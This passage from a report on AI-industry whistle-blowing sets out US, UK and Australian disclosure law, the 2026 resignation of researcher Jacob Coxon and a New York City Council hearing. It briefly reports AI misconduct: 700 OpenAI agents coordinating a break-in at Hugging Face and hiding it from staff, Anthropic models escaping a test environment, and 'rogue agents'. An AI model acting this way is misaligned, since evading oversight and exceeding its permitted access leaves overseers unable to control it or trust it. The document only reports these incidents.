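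How much a source's anonymity matters depends on the type of evidence. It hardly weakened the Meta case, because the company had confirmed that the document was authentic. It mattered much more for OpenAI's safety tests, where the dispute was over whether faster testing had missed anything. Senators would have needed to ask a tester which tests OpenAI had dropped and what earlier tests had found. No tester came forward publicly, and OpenAI's account of its testing efficiency went largely unchallenged.

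A committee can ask the company for records, as Grassley did with xAI, to recover part of what it loses when a source is anonymous. Its staff can also ask a reporter to pass the source a message offering a private interview.

### How companies search for the source

A journalist's promise of anonymity does not prevent an employer from searching its own systems. In February 2026 the technology news site The Information, citing one unnamed person, reported that OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. When an article about the company's internal affairs appeared, the team gave the text to the chatbot, which could search company documents and employees' email and Slack messages. The chatbot then identified files or channels that contained the published information, and who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*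 notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on the report. Its policy forbids leaks to the media but protects staff who report to a public authority. A search of this kind could expose both groups, because it lists everyone who could have seen the information. That list may include an employee who reported the same problem to a regulator and never spoke to a journalist.

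Every company has legitimate reasons to look for leakers, since the same methods can catch someone who sells trade secrets, but a leak also gives an employer a lawful reason to dismiss a critic. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in spring 2024 for leaking information. He had warned that its security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing key secrets, and said the dismissal was politically motivated. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) quotes OpenAI's reply that it appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right.

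### Whether the law protects a worker who talks only to the press

American law gives a worker who leaks anonymously to a journalist very little protection. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, and the main whistle-blower statutes protect disclosures only to the recipients they list. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lists federal agencies, Congress and the worker's superiors. Two auditors whom Boeing had dismissed for talking to a Seattle newspaper argued that the Act covered them because a press report could cause information to reach Congress. In 2011 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states rejected this argument and ruled that the Act does not protect leaks to the media.

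The result would probably be the same under the Dodd-Frank Act and the immunity for trade secrets, since neither covers disclosures to journalists. California's general statute protects reports to public bodies and certain people inside the company, but not to the press, so the xAI workers may have lost protection. Federal law requires online services to report child abuse images that they know about. A worker who reasonably believed that xAI was ignoring this duty could have told the authorities and relied on the Californian statute.

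Federal employees are better protected than employees of private companies. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some overnight flights. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for him because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. Ganz and Koch's objection that American law has no precedent for protecting public disclosure therefore applies only to private companies.

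The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives private workers one partial protection. It covers most employees below the rank of supervisor when they act together over their working conditions, which can include talking to the press. xAI staff who jointly complained about having to view disturbing material might qualify. Workers who criticise only the product generally do not qualify, since the Supreme Court held in 1953 that a television station could dismiss technicians who had attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute.

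Most states also have shield laws, which let journalists refuse to identify a source in court. These laws do not stop an employer from dismissing a source it has identified by other means.

The contracted tester would gain little from any of this. The tester is probably not an employee under the 1935 Act, and reporting a dangerous test result is not a complaint about working conditions. A newspaper could bring the result to the committee's attention within a day, but if the company identified the tester as the source, it could end the contract and sue for breach of confidentiality.

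## The resignations of September 2026 and the New York City Council hearing

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on the social network X that AI might soon kill everyone. Unlike the xAI workers who anonymously gave reporters details in 2025, he used his own name but gave almost no details. He published no documents and accused nobody of breaking a law. Within a week, members of Congress from both parties demanded action, and within a month he testified under oath to the New York City Council.

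### Coxon's warning and the companies' replies

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that he had done this research for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people at almost everything and can design its own successors. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

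That article's headline suggests that he had spent all three years at Anthropic, but Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that he had been there for just four months and gave up his equity when he left. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* also reports that he moved from OpenAI earlier in 2026. He must therefore have joined Anthropic around May, and most of his experience came from OpenAI.

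He criticised the two companies for different things. According to the summary of his posts in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, many OpenAI staff had not grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, but they believed that someone less careful would get there first if they stopped. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not settle in its internal chat. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure the researchers were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

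Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon openly, whereas most of the current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter had withheld their names. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that extinction could come within a few years.

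By 10 September two more safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, had announced their resignations. "There are no adults in the room," Engels told NBC News, according to Mint. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. Robinson's complaint deserves particular attention from legislators because outsiders learn about OpenAI's tests largely from the reports he oversaw.

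Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment on Coxon's posts. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman agreed within hours and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, quotes Amodei's reply to Coxon: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

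Facebook responded to Frances Haugen in 2021 by pointing out how junior she was. Anthropic could hardly dismiss Coxon in the same way, because its head of alignment science and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared his fears. But Amodei's agreement committed him to little. He warned that China could come to dominate the world if American companies held back and China did not, which gave Anthropic a reason to continue.

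### What Congress tried to pass

Coxon's posts followed a summer of AI incidents. A few weeks before he resigned, two reports described how 700 OpenAI agents had coordinated the July break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide it from the company's staff. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment. These incidents make it hard to say how much of the reaction in Washington was due to him. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for instance, justified their bill by pointing to "rogue AI agent swarms", according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

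Most of the proposals members promoted that month already existed. The table draws on Solender's two articles and on Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat), Senate | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control |
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), House | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
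| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), House | Require a "kill switch" that lets a person shut a model down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown |
| Bernie Sanders (Independent), Senate, and Greg Casar (Democrat), House | Pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence |
| John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), Senate | Unpublished in mid-September; builds on their earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability |

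Republican leaders controlled which of these came to a vote. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies "can self-police" and that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. He scheduled only one related measure, a narrow one on data centres, and the House was about to begin a six-week recess lasting until after the November elections. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, had asked for a special session on AI on 9 September, and other members circulated a letter urging Johnson to recall the House early. President Trump called the danger a "hoax".

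Coxon had made Johnson's position easier to defend. On 13 September, Coxon told NBC's *Meet the Press* that Congress should let the companies regulate themselves while it wrote a lasting framework, because he thought the people running them were "completely genuine" about wanting to slow down. Two days later, Johnson gave self-regulation as a reason why the government did not need to intervene.

The Senate requires 60 votes for most legislation, so a bill needed support from both parties. John Barrasso, the Republican whip, saw nothing ready for a vote, and several senators said their party's policy lunch on 15 September had not discussed AI regulation in depth. Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak, while the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, praised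 Trahan's work on a bill that would override them. Another senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

By 29 September the main Senate talks had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, as saying that the parties had not agreed on the bill he was negotiating with Klobuchar. A committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" period between the elections and the new Congress. The dispute over state laws, which had divided the two sides from the start, probably contributed, and Trump's opposition gave Republicans little reason to compromise. At the end of the month Trump signed an agreement with the companies that relied on voluntary steps. Chuck Grassley also failed to pass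 his bill for AI whistle-blowers.

### How the New York City Council got its witnesses

On 15 September, while Congress was preparing to leave, Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, wrote to Altman and Amodei asking them to send representatives to a hearing. She convened it as a Committee of the Whole, in which every council member can take part. World Journal's *紐約市議會下月辦AI安全聽證* describes this arrangement as rare. Menin also invited current and former company staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", as quoted in Chen (2026), *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*.

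Meta agreed to attend without much pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February and now called the business SpaceXAI, did not answer the council's requests. On 28 September Menin sent it a subpoena, her first use of that power as speaker, as Tissera reported in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI* (2026). The company replied by letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend.

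The hearing on 5 October lasted just over ten hours. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a public archive run by a civic technology group, counts 106 speakers. City officials said it was the first hearing of its kind in the world, although the US Senate had heard four AI insiders in 2024. Unlike the Senate hearing, the council's included witnesses sent by the companies as well as critics.

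### What the witnesses said

Coxon testified in person. He told the council that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in human extinction. He also said that AI systems would soon be able to do the research that improves them. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that he said tools like the city kill switch proposed by council members might help in the short term but probably would not keep people safe for long, and that developers of the most capable models needed to slow down.

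Menin asked how to balance the development of advanced models against competition with China. Alex Turner, who had researched alignment at Google DeepMind, replied by video that China was not the only potential adversary. He said there was a "reasonably high chance" that American companies were building one at home in the form of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) reports the exchange. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also appeared remotely and asked for more transparency and slower development.

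The company witnesses, who also appeared by video, were Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Logan Graham of Anthropic, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta. Menin asked each of them to quantify the risk of the worst case. Dwyer said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best" and concluded that none of the four could put a number on the risk. Dwyer's answer was reasonable as a statement of policy, but the council had asked what OpenAI believed, and Hubinger had already published his own estimate without being asked.

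Jumaane Williams, the city's public advocate and an elected watchdog over city government, asked the companies which safeguard they would resist most strongly and why, according to a press release from his office (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). Swissinfo's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York* reports that Menin also asked all four to promise under oath not to release a model that failed an internal or outside safety test. If a company made such a promise to a legislature and broke it, the contracted tester would have evidence of the release and could show members that the company had misled them, even if the release was lawful.

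The most important exchange for whistle-blowers concerned dismissals. Shortly before the hearing, The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that when members raised this, Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether OpenAI had fired them for that reason, but that it had strong policies against retaliation. A committee that compels a company to attend does not choose the witness, so the company can send someone who truthfully does not know the answer.

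### What became of the subpoena to SpaceX

Menin said before the hearing that she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The council formally notified SpaceX that it would go to the New York Supreme Court, a trial court. Two days after the council announced this, SpaceX agreed to testify, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior director of government affairs, appeared by video before the council's technology committee on 16 October.

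The committee also heard Devin Kim, one of the first employees of Musk's AI company, which had since dismissed him. Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX* reports that Kim testified the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. Castillo Madrid avoided questions about the dismissal. Menin said that she had generated sexualised images with her own face in Grok within seconds, and that the company's testimony about its focus on safety was not credible.

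Unlike the anonymous reports of 2025, the hearing gave legislators a named witness, a specific claim about company policy and a company representative to question about it, but questioning the representative produced little. SpaceX gave way before a judge ruled, so the council's power to compel a company based in another state remains untested. The threat of compulsion still worked quickly, whereas British MPs never got Mark Zuckerberg to appear.

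### Warning and disclosure

Menin and much of the press called Coxon a whistle-blower, but he fits the legal description poorly. He spoke after resigning, so Anthropic could not dismiss him. He told the public first and a legislature a month later. He identified no offence and, as far as anyone knows, revealed no confidential document. No company is known to have taken action against him, so he had nothing to seek a remedy for.

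A disclosure gives the recipient a new fact that they can check. William Saunders made one to the Senate in 2024 about OpenAI's weak security, and Kim also made a disclosure. A warning conveys a judgement. Legislators can weigh it by asking who holds it and on what grounds, but they usually cannot verify it in time to be useful. Whistle-blower laws deal mainly with disclosures. Even the statutes that cover lawful dangers tend to require a specific danger, and Coxon's warning was about the direction of a whole industry.

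Since 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has covered former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal, and workers can make these reports to an elected local body such as the council. Normally they must first try to raise the matter with their employer. A prediction that the industry will cause human extinction would probably not be specific enough, but a dangerous test result from a particular model might well be.

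Under this law the contracted tester would therefore have a better claim to protection than the most famous "whistle-blower" of the year. However, courts would probably apply the statute only to people who work in New York. A tester employed by a testing firm might be protected against that firm but not against the AI company. The statute also does not clearly prevent a company from suing over a confidentiality clause.

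Coxon did not need such a law, because opinions rarely breach a confidentiality agreement. Opinions can breach a non-disparagement agreement, but OpenAI had dropped its standard one in 2024, after Kokotajlo refused to sign. That episode probably did more than any statute to leave Coxon free to criticise OpenAI in 2026.

Those who dismiss Coxon's warning as mere opinion have a fair point about the forecast. He was a pretraining researcher, and access to a company's systems does not reveal the odds of human extinction. Experts with the same access disagree widely. AI companies have also discussed such dangers publicly for years, which sceptics see as a way of making their products sound powerful. By early October, Anthropic had warned of "existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its stock market listing, according to a headline in The Straits Times. That disclosure makes it harder to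 accuse the company of hiding the danger from investors, so Frances Haugen's route through the SEC would be less useful to its staff.

Coxon also made a factual claim, that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and that he had heard the same people "express fear privately". Outsiders could not have known this, but a legislature can investigate it by requesting internal messages or staff surveys, or by questioning them under oath. Hubinger supported this claim in reply and added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Legislators can ask the company about that without taking a view on extinction.

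The evidence that the fear is widespread is weaker. Coxon did not name the executives, and a few colleagues who agree with him on X are not a representative sample of the staff. Amodei's reply counts for more because he had commercial reasons to disagree. Together, these statements give a legislature good reason to believe that some senior people at Anthropic are seriously afraid of what they are building. They do not establish that the fear is justified, and there is less evidence about OpenAI, where Coxon said many colleagues had not faced the question.

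### Whether safety staff should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). A month earlier, Coxon had made a milder appeal, asking researchers to consider whether to keep quiet because progress seemed inevitable or to use the moment to push for different conditions, which they could do without resigning.

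Departures help a legislature because people who have left can testify with less to lose. All three of the council's best-known witnesses on 5 October had left the companies they discussed. Resignations also deprive a company of scarce expertise and of the reassurance that careful people work there.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at a company that he thought was trying its best. Staff who stay can argue against a release before it happens, and if they all left, people less worried about safety would run the tests. This case for staying depends on staff having real influence, and it resembles the reasoning that Coxon attacked at Anthropic, that someone worse would otherwise do the work. Engels considered the same choice at Google and resigned, while conceding that people there were "trying their best".

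Legislators also need sources who still work at the companies. Coxon could describe only four months at Anthropic, and his knowledge of OpenAI ended when he left earlier that year. AI changes so fast that such knowledge soon becomes dated. The current Meta employees who passed documents to Congress in 2025 could report what the company was still doing. A law that protects people only after they leave would encourage the departures Bengio wants, but it would also leave committees with fewer sources among current employees.

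## The United Kingdom and Australia: protection for telling a member of parliament

A company's current workers can inform a legislature more safely if the law names legislators among the people they may tell. Britain and Australia both have such a law, although neither wrote it with AI companies in mind. A British worker can take a concern to any member of the House of Commons on the same terms as to a regulator. An Australian worker can go to a member of any of the country's parliaments, but must normally report to a regulator first and then wait 90 days.

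### What the British Act protects

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 inserted a set of rules into the Employment Rights Act 1996, the main statute on workers' rights in England, Scotland and Wales. The amended text, *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2022), protects a worker who reveals information that, in her reasonable belief, tends to show one of these failures:

- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
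- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of the above

Since 6 April 2026 the list has also included sexual harassment, according to the government factsheet *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers*.

The fourth item matters most for AI, because a danger to health or safety counts even if the company has broken no law. The Right to Warn letter complained that American law usually lacks such a rule. The failure can happen in any country, so an engineer in a London office could report a decision that managers made in San Francisco.

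However, the Act may not protect warnings about improbable disasters, because it covers only failures that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen. In Kraus v Penna, a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A researcher who thinks that a new model has a 5% chance of helping someone to start an epidemic could not call an epidemic likely by that standard. She could argue that the Act requires only that people's safety be "endangered", and that a 5% chance of mass death endangers them already. This seems the better reading, but no tribunal is known to have applied it to an AI model.

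The worker must also reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026), tribunals usually consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, how serious it is and who is responsible. A disclosure about a dangerous model from a large company should easily meet this test. The 1998 version of the law also required good faith. Parliament dropped that condition in 2013, so a worker with a grudge can now win her case, though the tribunal may reduce her compensation.

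### Whom a worker can tell

Each route in the table requires the whistle-blower to reasonably believe that the information shows a listed failure and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The conditions become stricter the further the recipient is from the employer.

| Recipient | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| The employer, or another person responsible for the problem | None |
| A lawyer, for legal advice | None |
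| A prescribed person, meaning a regulator or other recipient on an official list | Reasonable belief that the matter is within the recipient's field and that the information is substantially true |
| Anyone else, including the press | Reasonable belief that the information is substantially true; no personal gain; one of three triggers; reasonable in all the circumstances |
| Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious | As above, but without the triggers |

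The most useful trigger is an earlier disclosure of much the same information to the employer or a prescribed person. A worker can also rely on a reasonable belief that her employer will punish her for using either route. The third trigger applies only where no prescribed person deals with the subject and she reasonably believes that the employer would hide or destroy the evidence. In deciding whether it was reasonable to go further, a tribunal looks at who received the information, how serious the failure was and what the first recipient did about it. The ban on personal gain would probably exclude a paid memoir.

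Any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer that tries to prevent a protected disclosure is void, including in settlements signed when the worker leaves. If British staff had signed OpenAI's old exit terms, the company could not have used them to stop a safety report that met the Act's conditions. But the Act protects only disclosures of information, so a non-disparagement clause might still stop a former employee from saying, as Jacob Coxon did, that the whole industry is reckless.

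A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to an employment tribunal. If an employee's disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal, the dismissal is automatically unfair. She needs no minimum length of service, and the usual limit on compensation does not apply, according to Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026). She can also ask for interim relief, an early order that usually continues her pay until the tribunal decides the case.

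### Members of Parliament on the official list

The government added MPs to the list of prescribed persons in 2014. As of spring 2026, the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014 lists "a member of the House of Commons" for "any matter specified in this column". An MP can therefore receive any report that a regulator on the list could receive, but no others. Members of the Scottish Parliament have had the same status since December 2022. The list does not include members of the House of Lords or parliamentary committees as such.

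No AI body is on the list either. It omits the AI Security Institute, the government organisation that tests the most capable models. It includes Ofcom for the Online Safety Act, as ministers promised in 2022, and the Information Commissioner for data protection. An AI worker's best option is probably the entry for local authorities that enforce health and safety law. That entry covers risks to the public's health and safety that result from people's work, which should include training and releasing a model. A local council would have little idea how to handle a report about a model, but because the entry is on the list, a worker can reasonably believe that an MP is allowed to receive the report.

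Most prescribed persons must publish a yearly report on the disclosures they receive, but MPs are exempt. In a 2022 debate, the minister explained that MPs have no regulatory function and are on the list to help constituents take their concerns to the right regulator (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) (Amendment) Regulations 2022 Debate*, 2022). The order does not limit workers to their own MP, however, so an engineer could write to the chair of the Commons science committee. Because MPs don't have to report, nobody knows how many workers use this route, or whether any of them work in AI.

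An MP can speak in the Commons without risk of a lawsuit, as Louise Haigh did for Sarah Wynn-Williams in September 2025. But an MP has no duty to investigate and cannot, acting alone, demand a company's files.

### What protects a committee witness

Parliamentary privilege, a separate and much older body of law, protects workers who give evidence to a committee. It rests on the Bill of Rights of 1689, which forbids any court to question proceedings in Parliament, and it covers oral evidence and written evidence that a committee has accepted. A company cannot sue a witness in a British court for defamation or breach of confidence over what she told a committee. Christopher Wylie, Sophie Zhang and Frances Haugen all had this protection for their evidence, regardless of any agreements they had signed.

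Parliamentary privilege does not cover a witness who repeats her evidence to a journalist outside the hearing, and it does not clearly cover conversations before a hearing. In 1958 the Commons voted by 218 to 213 that a letter from the MP George Strauss to a minister, criticising an electricity board, was not a proceeding in Parliament. If an MP's own letter may fall outside privilege, a worker's first email to an MP is hardly safer, and she would have to rely on the 1998 Act. Privilege also does not bind foreign courts or arbitrators, who could still enforce an American contract against a witness with American assets.

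Privilege protects a witness from lawsuits but not from being dismissed by an employer. Parliament can treat such a dismissal, or threats meant to keep someone from testifying, as contempt, an offence against the House. But its power to fine or imprison has fallen into disuse, so the likely penalty is a public reprimand, and Parliament cannot make a company rehire a witness.

The Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892 has stronger penalties. Parliament passed it after the Cambrian Railways dismissed a stationmaster, John Hood, who had given evidence on working hours to a select committee. The Commons summoned and admonished the directors. The Act makes it a crime to threaten, punish or injure a person for giving evidence to a committee of either House, unless the evidence was in bad faith. An offender can go to prison for up to three months, and the court can order compensation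 for lost wages or a lost position.

The 1892 Act has serious gaps. It protects people who have given evidence, but not someone who is threatened while still deciding whether to. A prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer punished the witness for testifying, which is difficult if the company blames a reorganisation. Prosecutions have been extremely rare, and British police could do little about a manager in California.

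A dismissed witness could also bring a claim under the 1998 Act, but parliamentary privilege might obstruct it. To decide whether she reasonably believed her testimony, a tribunal might have to question a proceeding in Parliament, which the Bill of Rights forbids. She would be safer if she had already sent the same facts to an MP or a regulator, since a tribunal can examine an ordinary letter.

### Whom a committee hears when no insider comes forward

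Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six MPs and six peers, held six public sessions on AI between autumn 2025 and February 2026. On 14 January 2026 it heard from James Drayson, head of the British start-up Locai Labs; the consultant Kay Firth-Butterfield; and Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, is misdated 2025.

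Baroness Kennedy asked what the platforms do before they release a product. An employee of a leading company could have answered from experience. Drayson, whose company adapts models that others have built, called the situation "the Wild West" because each company chooses its own tests, and explained why he keeps under-18s off his own chatbot. Serban described the leading companies' models as "brittle black boxes" that even experts do not fully understand. Both men described the industry in general, but neither could tell the committee which tests OpenAI or Meta had run and which they had left out.

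At the final session, on 25 February, the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Rob Sherman of Meta and Ginny Badanes of Microsoft, followed by the minister for AI. According to the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the chair, Lord Alton, opened by mentioning that Zoë Hitzig had resigned from OpenAI that month. She had warned in The New York Times that ChatGPT could manipulate people. He also recalled that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. The committee was using newspaper accounts of insiders to question executives from two other companies.

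Sherman said that when Meta releases a model, it publishes the evaluations it ran, the risks it considered and what it did about them. He also described how staff identify a model's "ideal behaviour" and train it accordingly. Reuters had made Meta's old chatbot standards public six months earlier, but the members depended largely on Sherman for information about the current rules. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee and attended as a guest, asked whether the companies were responsible for what their AI produces. Both witnesses accepted responsibility in general terms.

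The 1998 Act is awkward to apply to a joint committee because it treats MPs and peers differently. A worker at Meta who wrote privately to Onwurah, an MP, would have been telling a prescribed person. If she had written to Lord Alton, a peer who as chair was the obvious person to contact, she would have had to meet the stricter conditions for disclosures to the press.

### The contracted tester in Britain

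The tester's protection under the 1998 Act depends first on how the company arranged the work. If an agency supplied the tester to the AI company, the tester generally counts as a worker, and the Act treats whoever mainly set the terms of the work as the employer. A tester employed by an independent testing firm is protected against that firm, but usually not against the AI company, which could cancel the firm's contract. A consultant who runs her own business and has the AI company as one of several clients probably has no protection.

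The rest of the case is stronger. Releasing a model despite a dangerous test result can qualify as a danger to health or safety, even though the release was lawful. The tester could report it to the AI company itself, since the Act allows a report to whoever is responsible for the problem. The tester could also write to an MP on the committee if they reasonably believed the facts were substantially true. That letter would count as the earlier disclosure required before a wider one, and privilege would cover the hearing.

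The protection is weakest on confidentiality, because the Act voids gagging clauses only in agreements between a worker and an employer. If the AI company made the testing firm's staff sign its own non-disclosure agreement, that agreement may still bind them. Judges can refuse to enforce a duty of confidence when a disclosure is in the public interest, but the tester would have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a judge would do so.

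### Criticisms and the government's answer

Critics of the Act often point out that it leaves out many self-employed people, company directors without an executive role, and volunteers. They also note that a claimant can wait well over a year for a full tribunal hearing. Interim relief is meant to help during the wait, but only employees can ask for it. They must apply within seven days of dismissal and show that they will probably win, which is hard to do without a lawyer. Critics also object that a worker can claim only after the employer has harmed her, and that outside certain regulated sectors the Act does not oblige an employer to look into what she reported.

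The government commissioned an independent review, Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025). According to Hill Dickinson's *Government backed research questions effectiveness of current whistleblowing framework* (2025), the review found that a lack of trust discourages people from speaking up inside their organisations. The review made no formal recommendations, but Grant Thornton's *Appendices A to K* lists changes that people suggested. One was to replace "employer" in the Act with "relevant person". Depending on the wording, this could help the contracted tester more than any other change, because it might make the AI company answerable for retaliation against someone it does not employ.

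Members of both Houses have tried to go further:

- **An Office of the Whistleblower.** In July 2025 the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer proposed one in an amendment to the Employment Rights Bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* (2025). Dismissed whistle-blowers could have taken their cases to it. Gareth Snell, a Labour MP, had a separate bill for an office that could direct investigations and order redress. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2026.
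- **A duty to investigate.** The Lords added to the same Employment Rights Bill a duty on employers to investigate whistle-blowers' concerns, as Protect (2025), a charity that advises whistle-blowers, noted with approval. The duty did not become law.
- **The Public Office (Accountability) Bill.** This government bill, often called the Hillsborough law after the 1989 football stadium disaster, would require public officials to be candid with inquiries. Protect (2026) wanted it to strengthen whistle-blowing protection as well. WhistleblowersUK's *Hillsborough law makes an Office of the Whistleblower more important than ever* objects that it covers only public authorities. It would probably reach staff of the AI Security Institute but not those of an AI company.

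In November 2025 the minister Kate Dearden conceded that the law "may not be operating as effectively as intended", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2025). On 12 October 2026 the government opened a consultation that runs until 8 January 2027. It is expected to respond in 2027, according to Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026), and the law stays as it is until then.

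According to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026), the consultation asks whether the Act's list of wrongdoing is wide enough for the risks of AI, including risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. The existing category of danger to health or safety already covers a model that might kill people, but it fits less well where a model could help a hostile state to steal secrets or shut down a bank's computers. Adding a category to the Act would not be enough to bring such cases to MPs, because an MP may receive only matters on the official list. The government would have to add AI risks to that list too.

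Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026) describes two other proposals that could help AI staff. One would drop the requirement that workers believe information is substantially true when they disclose it to a prescribed person. MPs are prescribed persons, so this would make it easier to approach them. The other would give employees 14 days to seek interim relief. The government is also considering a duty on private employers with 50 or more staff to have proper procedures and follow up reports, though they would not have to investigate each one formally.

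The UK government sees no need for an independent body for whistle-blowers and prefers an AI-assisted tool to help workers find the right recipient among more than 90 prescribed persons. The tool could not direct someone working in AI to a specialist regulator, because Britain has no AI regulator. None of the seven topics in National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes Consultations on Whistleblowing and Employment Status* (2026) concerns evidence to Parliament.

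### Australia's 90-day rule

Australia rewrote the whistle-blower rules in its Corporations Act in 2019. They protect a company's officers and employees, anyone who supplies it with goods or services, and those suppliers' employees. They therefore cover the contracted tester, whether self-employed or employed by a testing firm. The worker needs reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct or "an improper state of affairs". The Act expressly includes conduct that represents a danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law.

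The first report normally goes to a senior person in the company, its auditor or a regulator. Only a report to a regulator opens the way to parliament. The main one is the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises companies and financial markets. A worker may then tell a journalist or a member of the federal parliament or of a state or territory parliament, if she meets these conditions:

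1. At least 90 days have passed since her report to the regulator.
2. She has no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone is dealing with the problem.
3. She has reasonable grounds to believe that a further disclosure would be in the public interest.
4. She has told the regulator in writing that she intends to make one.
5. She reveals no more than the recipient needs to understand the problem.

The 90 days do not apply if she reasonably believes that the information concerns a "substantial and imminent danger" to someone's health or safety or to the environment. She must still have reported to the regulator and given it written notice, but the Act sets no minimum interval between these steps.

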